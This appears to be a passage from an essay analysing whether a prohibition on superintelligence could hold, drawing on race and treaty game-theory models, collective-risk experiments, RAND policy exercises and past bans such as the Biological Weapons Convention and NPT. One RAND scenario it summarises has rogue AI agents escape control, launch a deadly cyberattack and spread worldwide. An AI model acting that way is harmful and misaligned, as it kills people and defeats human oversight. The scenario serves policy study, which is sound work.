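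The model probably overstates how reckless people would be, because it assumes that a disaster is never worse for a team than the victory of its most hated rival. If a disaster means human extinction, few governments would share that view. The model also gives teams no option to stop. It is therefore more useful for describing the danger without a ban than for judging whether a ban is possible.

### Adding the option to pause

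*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) changes both features. Two states choose whether to race or pause, and a loss of control can be far worse than defeat. A racing state that wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, an estimate based on surveys of AI researchers, while a pausing state that wins causes none.

In one case of the model, two equally capable states both know fairly well what superintelligence requires, and the winner gets everything. A state that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. According to the model's formulas, both states race if the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of winning. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game, where each does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. Above 8.9 times, a state pauses even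 if its rival races. If the loser still receives 30 percent of the benefit, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. When one state has a clear lead, it may pause while the weaker one races to overtake it.

The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which hosts the call for a prohibition. A bigger problem is that a "pause" in the model means developing superintelligence with maximum safety, so somebody still wins. A state that pauses gives up speed but keeps a chance of winning. Under a ban nobody would win, and a state confident of winning safely would have more to lose by signing. Roussel and colleagues have therefore shown that self-interest can favour careful development, but not that it can favour a ban.

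Two studies from RAND, an American research organisation, add other factors. According to Roussel and colleagues, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, includes the returns that states earn on AI investment before the race ends. A state that stops loses these returns immediately. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds existential risks that build up over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

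### Treaties that enforce themselves

A treaty with many members has another weakness, because each country may hope to benefit from the others' restraint without showing any itself. The economist Scott Barrett studied this problem in environmental agreements. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a paper on AI treaties, briefly summarizes his view that such treaties work when they are self-enforcing, meaning that their terms make it in each country's own interest to join and comply.

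A small example shows why this is hard. Suppose ten countries sign a treaty. Each country that complies loses 5 points and gives every country, including itself, 2 points. If all ten comply, each ends up with 15. But a country that leaves still gets 18 from the other nine, so it leaves. Others leave for the same reason until only three members remain. Those three get just 1 point each, but they stay because if one left, the other two would be better off leaving as well, and all three would get nothing. The seven outsiders get 6 each.

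Trade penalties can prevent this. A country that leaves the full treaty gains 3, so a penalty worth more than 3 would keep it in. Suppose members stop trading with outsiders, and an outsider loses 0.5 for each trading partner it loses. An outsider facing nine members loses 4.5 and would rather join, but one facing only three loses 1.5 and stays out. The treaty therefore needs a way to get past the early stage when it has few members, such as a rule that it takes effect only once eight countries have joined. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, restricted trade with countries outside it. Trade penalties also hurt the countries that impose them, so members must be willing to accept those losses.

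For AI, the obvious penalty would be to cut off the supply of advanced chips, which few countries could replace. But the example doesn't quite fit superintelligence, because a ban that covered only three of ten capable countries would bring far less than three tenths of the benefit. Suppose instead that each country gets 20 if all ten comply and nothing otherwise. A country that left would save 5 and lose 20, so free-riding would no longer be tempting. The members would be in an assurance game, but a single country that didn't believe in the danger could still undo the treaty.

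### Inspection and secrets

Inspectors can deter cheating, but they also learn things that a government wants to hide. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is why states make so few arms deals. They say fear of secret cheating isn't a sufficient explanation, because a state could always let the other side inspect.

In their model, one state may build weapons and the other monitors it. A deal needs enough inspection to deter the first state from cheating. But what the inspectors find, such as the location of military bases or weaknesses in the defences, could help the monitoring state to attack. If inspections reveal too much, the monitoring state does better by attacking than by keeping the deal, so the other state won't allow them. Suppose deterrence needs a one-third chance of detection, as in the earlier example, but the inspected government thinks that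 any inspection with more than a one-quarter chance would expose it to attack. Then no level of inspection is acceptable to both sides.

In this model, if inspection exposed no secrets, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. The monitoring state would see any cheating at once and could respond as it would have without a treaty, so the treaty wouldn't weaken it. This result is less reassuring for superintelligence, because being no worse off than in an open race could still mean that everyone dies.

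Coe and Vaynman found the trade-off in three settings that together account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use their findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which they could count through spying, but not air or ground forces. Because Coe and Vaynman chose the three settings, their evidence shows that the trade-off can block a deal, but not how often it does. Better technology may not solve the problem because, according to *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), small satellites and AI could make it easier both to check a treaty and to gain a military advantage from the checking.

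The problem is worst for technologies with both military and civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examined 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry them. They asked how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one, and how widely armies and businesses use the technology. Inspectors need to see more if the two versions look alike, and will discover more secrets if the technology is widely used. They call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control, which includes cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which had major verification problems.

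Civilian and military nuclear plants also look alike, but countries accept inspections because the plants are isolated from other military activity. Space technology shows that a dead zone can develop over time. States banned nuclear weapons in orbit in 1967, when the United States could still tell scientific satellites from armed ones fairly easily. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

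General-purpose AI seems to belong in the dead zone, because armies and businesses both use it widely and a data centre training a model can look much like one serving customers. A ban on superintelligence would be easier to check than a ban on military AI in one respect, because it would cover civilian and military projects alike and inspectors wouldn't have to tell them apart. They would still have to distinguish a forbidden training run from permitted computing. Their ability to do so depends on how well they can inspect chips without exposing the chips' other work.

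Fertility clinics also look alike whether or not they edit embryos. But an inspector in a clinic learns little that would help a foreign army and usually works for the clinic's own government. Concern for patients' privacy is unlikely to stop a government from enforcing its own law.

### The time left to respond

Even when inspectors catch a cheat, the other party needs time to react. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement's stability depends on how much the first state to defect can improve its chance of winning the race. Gan models how the time to react changes during a pause.

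In one model, two countries pause AI development when one is six months behind the other. Each would get a payoff of 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a successful secret advance and 1.0 from an open race. Cheating is no better than complying once the chance of detection reaches about 32 percent. At the start of the pause, the weaker country would need 12 months to catch up in secret, because much of its earlier progress came from copying the leader and it would have less and less left to copy. But both countries keep adding chips, doubling their compute every six months, so after two years a secret project would catch up in 5.7 months.

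Inspectors would then have to find cheating faster, which costs more. In Gan's example, after about 19 months the necessary monitoring costs more than either country gains from the treaty. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, and doubling it means the treaty can't start. These figures are discouraging because Gan is testing a proposal for a five-year pause between the United States and China. But they follow from payoffs chosen for illustration, and the time to react shrinks only because compute keeps growing. If the treaty also froze each country's stock of chips, the catch-up time in the model would stay at 12 months.

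A 32 percent chance of detection deters a country that calculates as the model assumes. If a leader miscalculated and cheated anyway, the secret project would have a 68 percent chance of success. Reducing that chance to 5 percent at the start of the pause would cost about four and a half times what either country would be willing to pay.

In Gan's model, the punishment for cheating is that the other country starts racing again. This threat is weak if a race is very dangerous. When Gan assumes an 80 percent chance of catastrophe in a race, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating. No amount of monitoring can then deter cheating until about six months of safety research have made a race easier to survive. Belief in the danger makes cheating less attractive, but it can also make this punishment less credible. Sanctions don't have this problem, though they may not be severe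 enough.

In Gan's model, inspection costs money but reveals no dangerous secrets, whereas Coe and Vaynman treat the expense as negligible and focus on the secrets. A real treaty would involve both the expense and the risk of exposing secrets, so Gan's dates probably overstate what governments would accept.

### The unilateralist's curse

A ban can also fail because someone sincerely believes that breaking it would help. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, a 2016 paper by Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg, describes this problem. Several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each judges separately whether it would do good. Any of them can be mistaken. If each acts on their own judgement, the action happens as soon as one person overestimates its value enough.

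For example, suppose a project would be harmful, and each of five laboratories has a 16 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it would be beneficial. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 58 percent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position give weight to the views of the others, for instance by holding a vote. If everyone else with the same evidence has decided against a project, the one person who wants to proceed is probably mistaken.

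The more actors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will break a ban. If each of *N* independent actors has a 1 percent chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^*N*. For five actors this is about 5 percent, and for 500 it is about 99 percent. Only a few companies can train the most advanced AI models, while there are many fertility clinics around the world. By this measure, an AI ban looks much more likely to hold than an enhancement ban.

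A ban on gene-edited children can survive a few breaches, while a single breach could defeat the purpose of an AI ban. If each of 500 clinics had a 1 percent chance of breaking the rules, about five would do so. With five AI developers at the same 1 percent, the chance of at least one breach would be about 5 percent, which may already be too high. If the 1 percent applied to each year, that chance would rise to about 78 percent over 30 years.

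The actors aren't really independent, since AI developers read the same research, hire each other's staff and watch their rivals. If they tend to make the same mistakes, a breach by at least one of them is less likely than the formula implies, but several breaches at once are more likely. Better training methods would also increase the number of groups able to break an AI ban.

### What the models leave out

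All these models depend on payoffs that nobody has observed. Gan acknowledges that there is no evidence for choosing the values given to survival and strategic control. Changing those values can completely change the results, so a model can't show whether a ban will work. Experiments with similar games have also found that people don't always choose the highest payoff.

The race and treaty models treat each country or team as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues point out that a president who faces voters every four years may prefer policies that hurt the country later. A company may also have different payoffs from its government. Its owners would receive much of the profit from a successful system but bear only a tiny part of the harm from a disaster that killed everyone, so a risk that deters a government might not deter them.

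Most of the models also assume that everyone agrees about the risk. Suppose one government in the earlier table puts the chance of a race ending in disaster at 5 percent and the other puts it at 20 percent. The less worried government cheats whatever the other does. The more worried one would comply if it could trust the other to, but it knows the other will cheat, so it cheats too. The two end up racing unless inspections and penalties are strong enough to restrain the less worried government.

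## What laboratory experiments and policy exercises show

Experimenters can pay people to play games like those in the models and check whether they choose the highest payoff. Many of the experiments most relevant to a ban are about climate change, which also requires everyone to give something up to avoid a shared loss.

### Paying together to prevent a loss

In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues put people in groups of six and gave each person €40. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which later repeated part of the experiment, describes the rules. In each of ten rounds, each player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the money paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change and the players kept whatever they hadn't paid in. If it fell short, they had a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of losing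 everything they had left, depending on the group.

Most groups missed the target. Even at a 90 percent risk, only about half reached it.

The failures at lower risk are unsurprising. A player who paid a fair share of €20 would keep €20 if the group succeeded. At a 10 percent risk, players in a group where nobody paid would keep €36 on average, so they did better by letting the fund fail. At 50 percent, the two outcomes were equal. A group clearly gained by reaching the target only at 90 percent, where the average for paying nothing was €4. Half the groups still failed at that risk level, which is the one that matters most for a ban.

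*Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* also reports that most groups missed the target by a small margin. A narrow miss is the worst way to fail, because the players had contributed most of what was needed and still faced the loss. A ban on superintelligence that all but one capable country obeyed could fail the same way.

Diplomats would have years to talk before signing a treaty, and talking seems to help. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected, even when the players came from different cultures. Committed free riders ignored the messages. The improvement came from cooperative players, who were less likely to give up when their group fell behind. The researchers suggest that climate negotiators may achieve more by building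 on existing goodwill than by persuading sceptics. This advice doesn't apply well to superintelligence. A willing country can cut its emissions further to make up for an unwilling one, but a laboratory that stops work can't cancel out a system that another laboratory builds.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Milinski's players knew how much money they needed to collect. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, compared a known threshold with an uncertain one. When players knew the threshold, the vast majority of groups paid enough to avoid catastrophe. When they knew only the range it fell in, most groups paid so little that catastrophe was certain. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be did not have this effect.

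Suppose ten players can each pay up to 20, and each loses 50 if the group's total falls below a threshold. If everyone knows the threshold is 100 and everyone pays 10, a player who paid 1 less would save 1 but lose 50, so nobody has a reason to pay less. This remains true if the loss is equally likely to be 20 or 80, because the average is still 50.

If the threshold is instead equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150, the group has to pay 150 to be sure of avoiding the loss. At that level, a player who pays 1 less saves 1 but raises the chance of catastrophe by only 1 percentage point, an expected loss to that player of 0.5. Every player has the same incentive to pay less, so the total collapses, although all ten would have been better off paying 15 each than losing 50 each.

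With a narrower range, from 80 to 120, paying 1 less raises the chance of catastrophe by 2.5 points and costs 1.25, so cooperation is stable again. Groups should therefore be able to cooperate up to a certain level of uncertainty and fail beyond it. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested this in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* by varying the range. Groups facing large uncertainty almost always ended in catastrophe, while those facing small uncertainty did better.

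Promises were also less reliable when players didn't know the threshold. Before paying, players proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount. When they knew the threshold, their proposals, pledges and payments matched closely. Otherwise, they pledged less than they had proposed and paid less than they had pledged.

Nobody knows how much compute, or what level of ability, would make an AI system uncontrollable. A company that wants to train a slightly larger model can argue that the increase adds very little risk, and it may be right almost every time. A treaty can set a clear legal limit, such as the 10^24 FLOP in the MIRI draft, but crossing that limit doesn't itself cause a disaster. The known threshold worked in the laboratory because anyone who let the group fall below it was certain to suffer. A compute threshold would have the same effect only if the penalty for crossing it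 were nearly as certain and severe.

A worse catastrophe can make up for some of the uncertainty. In the example with the wide range, cooperation becomes stable if each player stands to lose more than 100 instead of 50. Governments that expected superintelligence to kill everyone would presumably count the loss as enormous, so they might hold back even with no idea where the danger began. We can't learn whether they would from an experiment in which people lose a few euros.

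*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is no threshold. Warnings about a point of no return in AI could therefore make restraint more likely, even if researchers can't say where that point is. Human enhancement has no obvious equivalent, because the medical harm from editing embryos would grow with each injured child, without a point at which everyone suddenly loses. A ban on enhancement would probably have to depend more on law and penalties than on fear of a shared disaster.

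### Punishing people who don't contribute

In a public-goods game, each player can keep some money or put it into a common pot, which the experimenter enlarges and divides equally among the players. The group earns most if everyone contributes, but each player earns most by contributing nothing. In the best-known experiments, by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, contributions without punishment started at slightly more than half of players' money.

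In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) also let players fine each other after seeing what everyone had contributed. Players punished free riders heavily, and punished them more the further they fell below the group's standard. The possibility of punishment greatly increased contributions. Punishers had to pay for each fine and got none of the money back, which a purely selfish player would never do, so the threat of a fine would be empty if everyone were selfish. Fehr and Gächter called this behaviour "altruistic punishment" in the title of a 2002 paper.

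These results weaken the objection that no country would enforce a ban at its own expense. Even if a government would rather leave costly trade penalties to others, its voters could be angry enough at a cheat to support them. But a player in a laboratory can fine a stranger for a small fee and face no consequences after the game. A government that cut off a nuclear power's supply of chips would have to expect retaliation, and its voters might be much less keen on punishment once their own jobs were at risk.

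Fines also have more effect when the game continues. A player who loses money for contributing too little can contribute more in the next round, and others learn from the example. Fines therefore suit a ban on gene-edited children better than a ban on superintelligence, because once someone has built a superintelligence there might be no later chance to enforce the ban.

### An experiment framed as an AI race

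Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied rivalry more directly in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online and paired them to act as companies in a technology race. Their main analysis covers 338 people. In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and usually paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that it had a 20 percent chance of ending each round.

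The player who had gone furthest won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, which the two split if they tied. But a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk was proportional to the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Two players who always chose Safe for nine rounds, the expected length, would each earn 59 units. The table shows how often people chose Unsafe after the first round, and what two players who always chose it would have earned on average.

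| Maximum risk of a setback | Unsafe choices | Average earnings if both always choose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 61 units |
| 60% | 56% | 27 units |
| 90% | 56% | 7 units |

At a 10 percent maximum risk, racing recklessly did not reduce players' average earnings. At 90 percent, it would have cost a pair nearly all its earnings, yet people still chose Unsafe more than half the time. One likely reason is that a little cheating was very profitable. Over nine rounds, a player whose rival always chose Safe could win outright by choosing Unsafe once. At a 90 percent maximum risk, that player would have a 10 percent chance of losing everything but would earn about 99 units on average.

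Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90 percent than at 60 percent, but found no difference. They added the 10 percent version after seeing the early results. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it didn't.

Their main findings come from analyses they had not planned. In one of these, a player whose rival had just chosen Unsafe had more than twice the odds of choosing it too. In the planned analysis, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, this effect was much smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the apparent copying may therefore just reflect pairs in which both players liked to take risks.

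The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed analyses, when both players had just chosen Safe, those who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe next, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of two versions. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those in the lead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again.

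The experiment is still useful as a warning that people may take large risks to win even a small prize. It is less useful for judging a ban, because the players couldn't agree to stop, and a setback hurt only the person who had taken the risk. The players also had only a few pounds at stake and no shareholders, voters or safety staff to answer to. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest adding monitoring, binding commitments and a coordinated slowdown to future versions, which would test much more directly whether a ban could hold. The Future of Life Institute, which hosts the call to prohibit superintelligence, helped fund Han's work.

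### Games with officials and experts

Policy exercises are less controlled than laboratory experiments, but their players and problems are more realistic. Intelligence Rising began in 2018 as a loosely structured role-play and became a more formal tabletop game in 2019. Players represent governments and AI developers, including Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) draws on the first 30 events and presents the game as a way to explore plausible futures, find critical decisions and educate participants.

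The game's three lead facilitators later reviewed the games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024, with an independent party questioning them about what they had learned. Their lessons are therefore the judgements of people who know the game very well and also designed or ran it. All the players start out trying to develop radically transformative AI, so if they race, this may reflect the objective the organisers gave them as much as what governments would do.

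RAND has run a larger series of exercises on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person. Rich Girven, writing for the RAND team, counted 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios. He described the goal as "not prediction but preparedness".

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, summarise six sessions of a policy exercise. Players first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. Then an American company claimed to have reached it already and asked for government help. The players had to advise the president of the United States on how to respond.

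The players disagreed, mostly according to what they feared. Those who thought falling behind China was the greater threat wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players who expected the first country with AGI to gain a lasting lead also favoured more aggressive action. This fits the models, in which whether a state races depends on its beliefs about the danger and the prize. Experienced people can hear the same briefing and still disagree about both.

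Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, ran four sessions in which players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former American officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Each session began with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible until a week later in the scenario, when the players learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

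The players' willingness to work with China depended on whether they blamed China or a rogue AI for the attack. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent any Chinese move against Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down computer networks. They recognised that they could hardly do both. A danger from AI itself could therefore bring rivals together, but only if they identified it correctly and quickly enough.

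Neither RAND exercise can show how often the United States and China would agree on restraint, because all the players were advising the American side. They also didn't have to get a treaty through the Senate or explain to voters why a rival might be cheating. The organisers had decided in advance that China was racing, or that an AI had escaped, but governments would have to act without such certainty if they wanted a ban to prevent a crisis like these.

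## How past prohibitions on technology have fared

Governments and scientists have tried to prohibit several technologies, and some of those prohibitions are more than fifty years old. Unlike players in an experiment, the people involved had real weapons, profits and careers at stake. The Biological Weapons Convention bans weapons made from germs and toxins. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids most states from acquiring nuclear weapons, and the Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. At the Asilomar conference of 1975, biologists replaced a voluntary pause on some genetic engineering with safety rules. The United Nations tried to write a treaty against human cloning, but in 2005 it adopted only a non-binding declaration.

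| Case | What parties gave up | Where the line lay | How breaches came to light | Penalties | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | A class of weapons | The purpose of the work | Mainly defectors | None for the Soviet Union | In force since 1975, but the Soviet Union never complied |
| Nuclear weapons | The bomb, except for five states | Building a weapon, though fuel plants also have civilian uses | Inspectors, spies and satellites | Sanctions and sometimes bombing | Since 1970, with one member leaving and building weapons |
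| Ozone | Chemicals that had substitutes | A list of named chemicals | Air measurements | Trade limits and diplomatic pressure | Since 1989, with one large lapse |
| Asilomar | Some experiments, for a few months | Types of experiment | Colleagues and journalists | Lost funding and reputation | About eight months, then rules |
| Human cloning | Cloned babies | Clear for births, disputed for research | No confirmed breach | National laws only | About 30 years without a confirmed birth |

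### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American programme of offensive biological weapons in November 1969. Britain, which had already given up its own, proposed a treaty that would ban research on such weapons and allow on-site inspections. American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). Their removal made the treaty easier to agree, since neither government had to let foreign inspectors into its laboratories, but very hard to enforce.

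The Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme grew to 40 or 50 sites, including at least seven plants that together could start making thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, describes how the programme used genetic engineering from about 1972 to create germs better suited to war than natural ones. Soviet biology was behind the West's, and Zilinskas thinks scientists stressed the military uses of genetic engineering to get the field established in the Soviet Union. Professional ambition therefore seems to have helped break the ban, alongside any military motive. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who wrote a long history of the programme together, could not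 establish why the leadership wanted the weapons or whom it meant to attack, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union was violating the treaty. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. In January 1984 the US administration told Congress that Moscow was breaking the treaty. But according to the University of Kent's *Biopreparat*, the full extent of the programme emerged only after two senior insiders defected. The first, Vladimir Pasechnik, left in October 1989, more than fourteen years after the convention took effect.

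Nobody punished the Soviet Union for breaching the ban on biological weapons. American and British leaders and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister about the secret programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev kept denying it, though Leitenberg says Politburo documents prove he knew. The same governments were negotiating with him over German reunification, which may be why they didn't push harder. Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992, but talks on opening Russia's military laboratories ended in 1996 without success. American and European programmes achieved more by paying to convert many of the civilian sites, and foreigners gained access to them.

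In April 2025 the US State Department (2025) still judged that Russia and North Korea, two of the 186 parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, had offensive programmes. Russia now denies that even the Soviet programme was offensive, and the department keeps some of its evidence secret, so outsiders can't fully check the accusation. The convention's wording makes such disputes hard to settle. It forbids germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no protective or peaceful justification, so the same experiment can be legal or illegal depending on its purpose. The department says it has difficulty telling some of Iran's permitted health and defence research from prohibited work.

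A party to the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. Russia first used this procedure in 2022, over American activities in Ukraine, and only Russia and China voted for its resolution, according to the Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind*.

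Parties to the convention decide by consensus, which makes it hard to add the inspections it lacks. Russia's procedural objections reduced the December 2025 annual meeting to formalities, and it closed the day it opened, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025). A separate working group discussing how to restart work on verification had settled most of its text by August 2026, with one week of talks left in December, CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports.

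### Nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed states. Today there are nine, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). This comparison slightly overstates the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because Kennedy was arguing for arms control and had reason to stress the danger. Some countries that could have built a bomb also relied on American protection and may not have wanted one badly.

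Nuclear weapons have spread more slowly since the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Six states probably had the bomb by then, including Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. Four more have built one in the 56 years since: India, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa, which later dismantled its weapons. That is about one new nuclear state every four years from 1945 to 1970, and one every fourteen years afterwards. The treaty doesn't explain all of the slowdown, since the states that wanted the bomb most tended to get it first.

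The NPT's terms made it easier to agree. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their weapons if they joined, in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament. Other members gave up a weapon that most of them didn't have, and the treaty promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. The NPT therefore limits the spread of nuclear weapons but doesn't eliminate them. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a similar exemption for superintelligence would be useless, because letting five states build it would be as dangerous as letting everyone do so.

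Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the nuclear material that members declare. Iraq hid a large weapons programme from them until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then sought wider powers to look for undeclared sites. Syria never declared the building at al-Kibar that Israel destroyed in 2007. The IAEA later detected particles of processed uranium there and concluded that the building was very likely a reactor.

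Penalties have depended on how strong the offender is. North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Sanctions have not made it disarm, and nobody has bombed its weapons sites. Iran, which has no known nuclear weapon, faced years of sanctions and censure by the IAEA's board before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. This difference is discouraging for a superintelligence ban, because the states most likely to cheat include some that already have nuclear weapons.

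The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has lasted, even though its 191 members failed to agree on a final document at their review conference in May 2026, the third such failure in a row. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the deadlock to a dispute over Iran. Negotiators had even removed the draft's expressions of concern about North Korea's nuclear programme. A prohibition can apparently last a long time even when its members can't agree on how well it is working.

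### The ozone layer

The 1987 Montreal Protocol is the clearest success of the five. It covers a list of chemicals, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. *Lessons for COP30*, an Earth.Org article that is otherwise pessimistic about environmental treaties, credits the protocol with phasing out 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances.

Governments were asking for a fairly small sacrifice. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for most uses, and consumers could still buy refrigerators. Developing countries got ten extra years to meet the first limits, and money toward their costs from a fund that richer countries paid into. Together with the trade restrictions described earlier, these terms gave reluctant governments reasons to join and stay, and every country eventually joined.

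The protocol's main test came from CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam. Countries were supposed to stop producing it by 2010, with minor exceptions. In 2018 scientists led by Stephen Montzka at NOAA, the American weather and oceans agency, reported that emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012. The amount in the air was still falling, but more slowly than it should have. Investigators from an environmental group found Chinese foam makers that admitted to using it, and in 2019 other scientists used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace a large part of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities inspected factories and prosecuted some offenders. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

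The scientists didn't need China's permission to measure the air, so nobody could block the discovery. The Chinese government also had no strategic interest in CFC-11, and so had little reason to defend a few foam makers. But the increase in emissions went undiscovered for about five years. The ozone layer could tolerate that delay, since CFC-11 does its damage slowly and the extra emissions were small compared with those of the 1980s. For superintelligence, a five-year delay would be almost as long as the MIRI drafters think it might take to reduce the risk substantially.

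### Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off certain experiments until they had assessed the dangers. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

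About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume under precautions matched to the risk. Low-risk experiments needed little more than good laboratory practice, while others required sealed facilities or bacteria too weak to survive outside. The most dangerous experiments stayed off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into guidelines in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

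Asilomar shows that scientists can stop promising work voluntarily, but they sacrificed little, because they lost only a few months on some experiments and the biotechnology industry hardly existed yet. Most of the leading researchers also depended on a few public funders, so a laboratory that broke the rules could lose its grants. Scientists at the University of California, San Francisco used an unapproved piece of bacterial DNA in work on the insulin gene. They destroyed the material and repeated the experiment with an approved piece, but the incident still became a public embarrassment in 1977.

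The Berg group asked for a moratorium and got one, so the return to work wasn't a failure. But it is a warning to anyone who hopes a pause will become a permanent ban, because there was little support for extending the pause once researchers had a way to proceed that they considered safe. The organisers also limited the discussion to laboratory safety and left out biological weapons, while the Soviet weapons programme was secretly adopting the same technique.

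### Human cloning

The birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996 suggested that scientists might one day clone a person. In 2001 France and Germany asked the United Nations to draft a treaty against reproductive cloning, which means creating a baby with nearly the same DNA as an existing person. Hardly any government defended reproductive cloning, so a treaty should have been easy to agree on.

The dispute was about whether to also ban research in which scientists hoped to clone embryos, take stem cells from them after a few days and use the cells to study or treat disease. The United States, Costa Rica and others wanted to ban this research because it destroys embryos. They thought a treaty against cloned births alone would implicitly approve of creating embryos in order to destroy them. Britain, which licensed such research, and several other countries wouldn't sign a treaty that outlawed it. Many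 governments on each side therefore preferred no treaty to the other side's version.

In November 2003 a United Nations committee voted by 80 to 79 to postpone discussion of a treaty on human cloning. Delegates gave up on the treaty the following year, and in March 2005 the General Assembly instead passed a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It asks countries to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". Supporters of cloning research could read this wording as not applying to their work.

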